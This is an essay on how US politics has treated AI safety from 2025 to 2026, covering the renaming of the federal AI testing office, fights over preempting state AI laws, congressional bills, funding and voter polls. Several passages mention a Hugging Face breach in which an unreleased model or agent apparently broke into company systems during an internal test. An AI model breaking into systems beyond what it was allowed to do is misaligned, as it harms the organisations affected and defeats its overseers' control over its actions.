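OTA had broader support in 1995 and came much closer to winning. The gun researchers lost heavily in 1996, but their supporters kept asking for funding for more than two decades, and one party eventually made it a priority. This is some evidence that attack from one side can give a field a committed defender on the other. But the researchers had to wait a long time for that party to win a chamber, and their programme remains exposed when its opponents control the White House.

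The difference probably owes more to the gun programme's place inside a larger agency. Budget size does not explain it, because the gun programme was much smaller than OTA. The CDC went on counting gun deaths throughout, and it kept an injury centre that could take the new money in 2020. OTA's staff had dispersed, so reviving the office meant rebuilding an institution, and by then legislators could cite the GAO as a reason not to do so.

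Gun violence also kept returning to the news. Each mass shooting gave reporters a reason to ask why the government knew so little about it, although Sandy Hook shows that public attention was not enough while Republicans held the House. OTA's nearest equivalent came in April 2018, when senators questioned Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and late-night comedians mocked how little the senators understood about his company. Two months later, a proposal to reopen OTA received four more votes than it had the previous year.

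## What has attack from both sides done to AI safety so far?

The federal office that tests advanced AI models has a budget of $10 million a year, less than half of what Congress was spending on its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The AI office is still open, but it has had three names. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that uses the president's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence."

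### How the institute lost the word "safety"

The changes began within weeks of Trump's return to office. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. In March, *Wired* reported that the institute's parent agency, NIST, had rewritten its agreement with its research partners, a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations. In the old agreement, NIST listed AI safety and fairness among the skills it wanted, and encouraged partners to find and fix models that discriminated by race, gender, age or wealth. In the new one, NIST left all this out, along with work on labelling synthetic content, and asked partners to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

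When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name in June, he justified it by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". This is the clearest case of the censorship charge changing an AI safety institution, because the official responsible for the institution made the charge himself.

Lutnick kept the work on catastrophes, however. He kept the tests for help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, as well as the voluntary agreements with AI companies, and told the centre to examine foreign models too. Most of the work he removed was on bias, fairness and faked content, which AI ethics scholars cared about. The left had complained that the field neglected these subjects, and the right's attack made the centre neglect them more.

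The renamed centre also began to measure political speech. In autumn 2025 it published an evaluation that counted how often models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese government. They did so four times as often as the American models in the comparison. The institute's 2024 evaluations of Claude and o1 had no such measure. An American company thinking of building on a Chinese model has good reason to want this information, but officials could use the same method to score an American chatbot's answers about American politics.

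Britain's Labour government narrowed the remit of its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, renaming it the AI Security Institute and saying it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers did not accuse the institute of censorship. They may have wanted to please Washington, but security spending is also easier to defend than spending on "safety", which people interpret in several ways. The institute now has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart.

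### Directors, secrecy and the White House

The American centre's troubles grew in 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, describes a "tiny" office that has lost staff, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre no longer published its reports on how safely particular models performed.

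The White House then took closer control. In October it planned to move three senior officials from the centre to its own staff, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

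The censorship charge explains the changes of 2025 much better than those of 2026. The official who defended the October plan talked about coordination, and David Sacks, the field's best-known opponent in the administration, had already left his White House post but still sits on the president's technology advisory council. Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre in the spring, which suggests a struggle over who would run it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil liberties organisation, offers another explanation in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, a fuller version of the same Associated Press story. He thinks the administration wants to treat model safety as a national security issue that requires secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

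Toh and other civil rights advocates wanted the government to do more testing. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role official testing would have if companies set up their own evaluations or hired outsiders to do them. So critics who care mainly about present harms were defending a centre that now tested mostly for cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so at least one of the companies it tests was not trying to weaken it.

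The centre still has no permanent basis in law. In October 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and non-profit groups asked Congress to give the institute one, but Congress did not act. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would do so and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. Committee approval is an early step, but the bill shows that a Republican was willing to work for an office his own party's administration had accused of censorship.

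### State laws and the attempts to override them

State legislatures passed many AI laws while politicians in Washington argued. States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Few of these laws concern catastrophes. The main exceptions are California's 2025 law on safety plans and a similar one that New York's governor signed that December.

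Supporters of light regulation responded by trying to have the federal government override state AI laws, which lawyers call preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), a report for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, describes two failed attempts by Republican leaders to attach such a ban to bills that Congress had to pass. Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz soon sent Congress a proposal.

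The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. It also took up the complaint about "woke" AI, warning that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the Colorado law, and that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new law is based mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Polis, a Democrat, had asked for changes when he signed the original in 2024, so the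 lawsuits may only have hurried him.

Critics often aim the censorship charge at people who fear catastrophe, but so far it has done more damage to rules against discrimination than to rules meant to prevent catastrophe. Colorado's law was about bias, as was much of the work that NIST dropped in 2025. California's safety law faced the same executive order, but Congress had not passed a statute to override that law by the end of November 2026.

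Most of the pressure for an override had little to do with speech. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that an override would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption, so the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, also argued that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses. Officials and investors added that America must not fall behind China.

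Opponents of the ten-year ban on state AI laws came from both parties and had different reasons. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who led the final move against the ban, said it could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". By mentioning conservatives, she made a familiar complaint about censorship into a reason to keep state laws. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that governors from both parties asked in November 2026 to keep their authority to protect consumers, workers and children, while accepting that Washington should deal with national risks.

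*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in which Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, drew nearly the same line. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state borders to the federal government. His bill would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, but he withdrew it earlier that year and planned to bring it back. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, was on the same panel and wants Congress to copy the strongest state protections into national law. The two men could together oppose a broad federal override of state laws without agreeing on how dangerous advanced AI is.

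### Congress after the Hugging Face breach

The Hugging Face incident had more visible effects on Congress than either line of criticism. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July 2026, and two days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day, though they had begun work on it before the disclosure. Their June draft would have overridden state rules for three years. One AI safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

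The details below come mainly from Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

| Bill | House sponsors | Main provision | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | The Homeland Security Department could order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | In committee |
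| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Federal oversight of developers whose models take more than 10²⁶ operations to train; no new state duties on risk transparency, audits or incident reports | Trahan is rewriting it |
| American AI Security Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | The National Security Agency would test models before release for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, for 30 days with a possible extension of 30 more | In committee |

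Republicans who believed the censorship charge had an obvious reason to oppose the Kill Switch Act, which would give the Homeland Security Department new powers over AI companies. The department contains CISA, the cybersecurity agency that Republicans accuse of suppressing lawful posts. Moran sponsored the bill anyway. The bills' focus on weapons, hacking and loss of control may have helped, since none of the provisions in the table concerns a model's political output.

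The Kill Switch Act might not have covered the breach that prompted it. The act applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing. The breach began during an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed compulsory federal testing of advanced models. A week after Jacob Coxon's resignation, they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). On 19 November 2026, House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with seven Republicans among its 26 founding members (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The founders said they acted because of the Hugging Face breach and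 Anthropic's similar disclosures.

The White House kept its AI safety rules voluntary. An executive order of 2 June told agencies to set up a framework under which developers could give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order also ruled out compulsory licensing. On 29 September six technology companies signed a safety accord at the White House that provided for internal controls and outside auditors. Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing", and ABC News reported in November that his administration had not said how it would check on them. By then he had put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Trump usually argues against a slowdown by citing competition with China, which could explain his choice of voluntary rules at least as well as any worry about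 censorship.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, taking at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trahan plans to rewrite her bill to let states keep laws stronger than the federal one, and to add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. The bill would then be stronger on safety but less bipartisan, and it would still need the signature of a president who opposes compulsory rules.

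### Money for testing, research and elections

Public funding for AI safety in America has grown much less than attention to the subject. In 2024 Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute, and the centre's allocation in November 2026 was still $10 million. Inflation has reduced the value of that sum while models have become more numerous and powerful. Officials cited censorship as a reason to change the institute's mission, but the published accounts do not link censorship to the budget. The flat budget could count as survival, since the hostile administration closed or cut many other programmes.

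Private donors kept funding AI safety. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited applications for about $40 million in grants for technical safety research, to be awarded over five months. Sacks attacked its grants that autumn, but because they came from a private foundation, he could not cancel them the way officials cancelled grants for misinformation research. Critics on both sides object to the field's dependence on a few wealthy donors, but that dependence shielded it from the government.

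Much of the new money went into elections. Leading the Future, the fund that campaigns against regulation, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Its backers include AI executives and investors who would pay the costs of regulation, so their interests are enough to explain the fund. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates in both parties who favour AI safeguards. The donation helps advocates of regulation but gives critics another reason to say that a company is buying the rules it wants.

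### Allies on the left and right

Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, published in February 2026, argues that the left has largely refused to take advanced AI seriously. It quotes *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, which all describe chatbots as systems that rearrange old text or predict the next word without understanding anything. The essay traces this view to a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and two colleagues that called language models "stochastic parrots". It counters that learning to predict words across an enormous range of text may force a model to build some representation of the world, and that "predicts the next word" is a poor description of models that developers now train to reason through problems step by step. It suggests that climate sceptics made a similar mistake when they said carbon dioxide could not matter because it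 makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere.

The distraction claim often depends on this view of AI, but the Hugging Face breach showed that agents can break into a company's systems whether or not they understand anything. The essay's evidence is limited because a few magazines and podcast hosts don't represent the whole left. Its publisher also has a stake in the dispute because it receives money from some AI safety donors.

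Bernie Sanders is the essay's main exception. He met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at their institute in Berkeley that February. In September 2026 he proposed a bill to ban superintelligence and appeared with Steve Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Companies say they can't slow down because China would win. This is also the White House's main reason for speed, and both men reject it. Texas Public Radio quotes Bannon asking at the assembly why Americans let the Chinese Communist Party "drive" them. But Sanders wants a treaty with China and Bannon wants to cut it off, and those plans are hardly compatible.

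Sanders, Bannon and Hawley all distrusted the people who own AI companies before they took an interest in AI safety. Alex McCoy, who led work with the left at Humans First, wanted to build on that distrust. He told Transformer that protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres were about "symptoms" of a deeper problem, unrestrained billionaires seeking enormous power. He thought the same campaign should include worries about extinction. Anton Leicht objected that the coalition would drop the issue of extinction as soon as it became inconvenient, and that a badly run mass movement could damage the field's credibility as a source of expertise.

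Humans First had given up McCoy's approach by the end of April 2026. The field therefore had allies on both sides, but no single organisation could hold them together. A reputation for effective altruism made the work harder. A former Biden official, quoted in Politico and then in Transformer, said people in Silicon Valley see effective altruists as almost as left-wing as Senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil".

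Most of these allies did not answer their own side's accusation against AI safety. Hawley and Sanders proposed limits on companies that their voters already disliked, so Hawley did not need to clear AI safety of censorship and Sanders did not need to show that extinction is more urgent than bias. Such support is easier to win, but it may not extend to technical research or to a testing office that works closely with those companies.

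### What voters think

Opinion on AI was almost the same in both parties in 2025, but some later polls show gaps. The table uses Pew Research Center (2025), a Politico poll of 2,064 adults reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), and an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Politico grouped people by their 2024 vote.

| Poll | Opinion | Democrats or left | Republicans or right |
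|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| Pew, 2025 | Trusts the United States to regulate AI effectively | 36% | 54% |
| Politico, September 2026 | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 72% | 61% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Development should pause to reduce the risks | 58% | 44% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% |

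The questions in the table differ, so it does not prove that the parties moved apart. But the 2026 gaps are widest on the speed of development, where Trump had taken a clear position. In the Politico poll, people on the right favoured a pause by only 44% to 40%, compared with 58% to 28% on the left. Some Republicans may have followed Trump, while others may care more about competing with China, which Republicans rated as more important than Democrats did in the AP-NORC poll.

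The worry is widely shared. On each side, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Most Democrats and most Republicans told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. Left-wing voters were, if anything, more worried than right-wing ones, unlike the writers Transformer criticises. The distraction claim may be influential in magazines and universities, but it has not persuaded most of the left that worrying about extinction is silly.

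Other findings need more caution. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters preferred compulsory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 14%, with large margins in both parties. But the institute campaigns for such standards, and "no regulation" is an unattractive alternative. An exit poll in November found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also approved more than 40 measures to restrict data centres. The exit poll may not contradict David Shor's earlier polling, in which AI ranked low, because voters can call many issues major when they don't have to rank them. It also combined AI with data centres, so it does not separate fear of extinction from anger about electricity bills.

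Few Americans told AP-NORC that either party was better at handling AI, although 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. That may change, because a study covered in PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* found signs that people's beliefs about AI are lining up with their politics. Worries about jobs could also widen the gap between the parties. A survey described in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* found that 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing work or hours to AI.

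*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) is the closest large experiment to a test of whether politicians' statements drive people apart. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement from an invented politician about the effects of AI and automation on the economy, and a control group read nothing. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to act by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People responded more to the statement that contradicted what they already believed, so opinions moved closer together.

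The optimistic and balanced statements also made people about three percentage points less willing to sign a petition. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why politicians had avoided the subject, since raising it neither divided voters nor mobilised them. But the paper has not been peer reviewed, and its invented politician had no party and talked about jobs, so it can't show what happens when Trump calls AI risk a hoax or Sanders calls for a ban. Researchers could test this by giving people the same warning about extinction, attributed to a Republican, a Democrat or nobody.

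No published experiment appears to have tested what attack from both sides does to AI safety. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a registered trial that ran from August to November 2026, asked participants to think about one part of their identity and then divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different effects of AI. It also measured support for policies on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. Its results may show whether appeals to identity split people over AI, but the four policy subjects do not include extinction risk.
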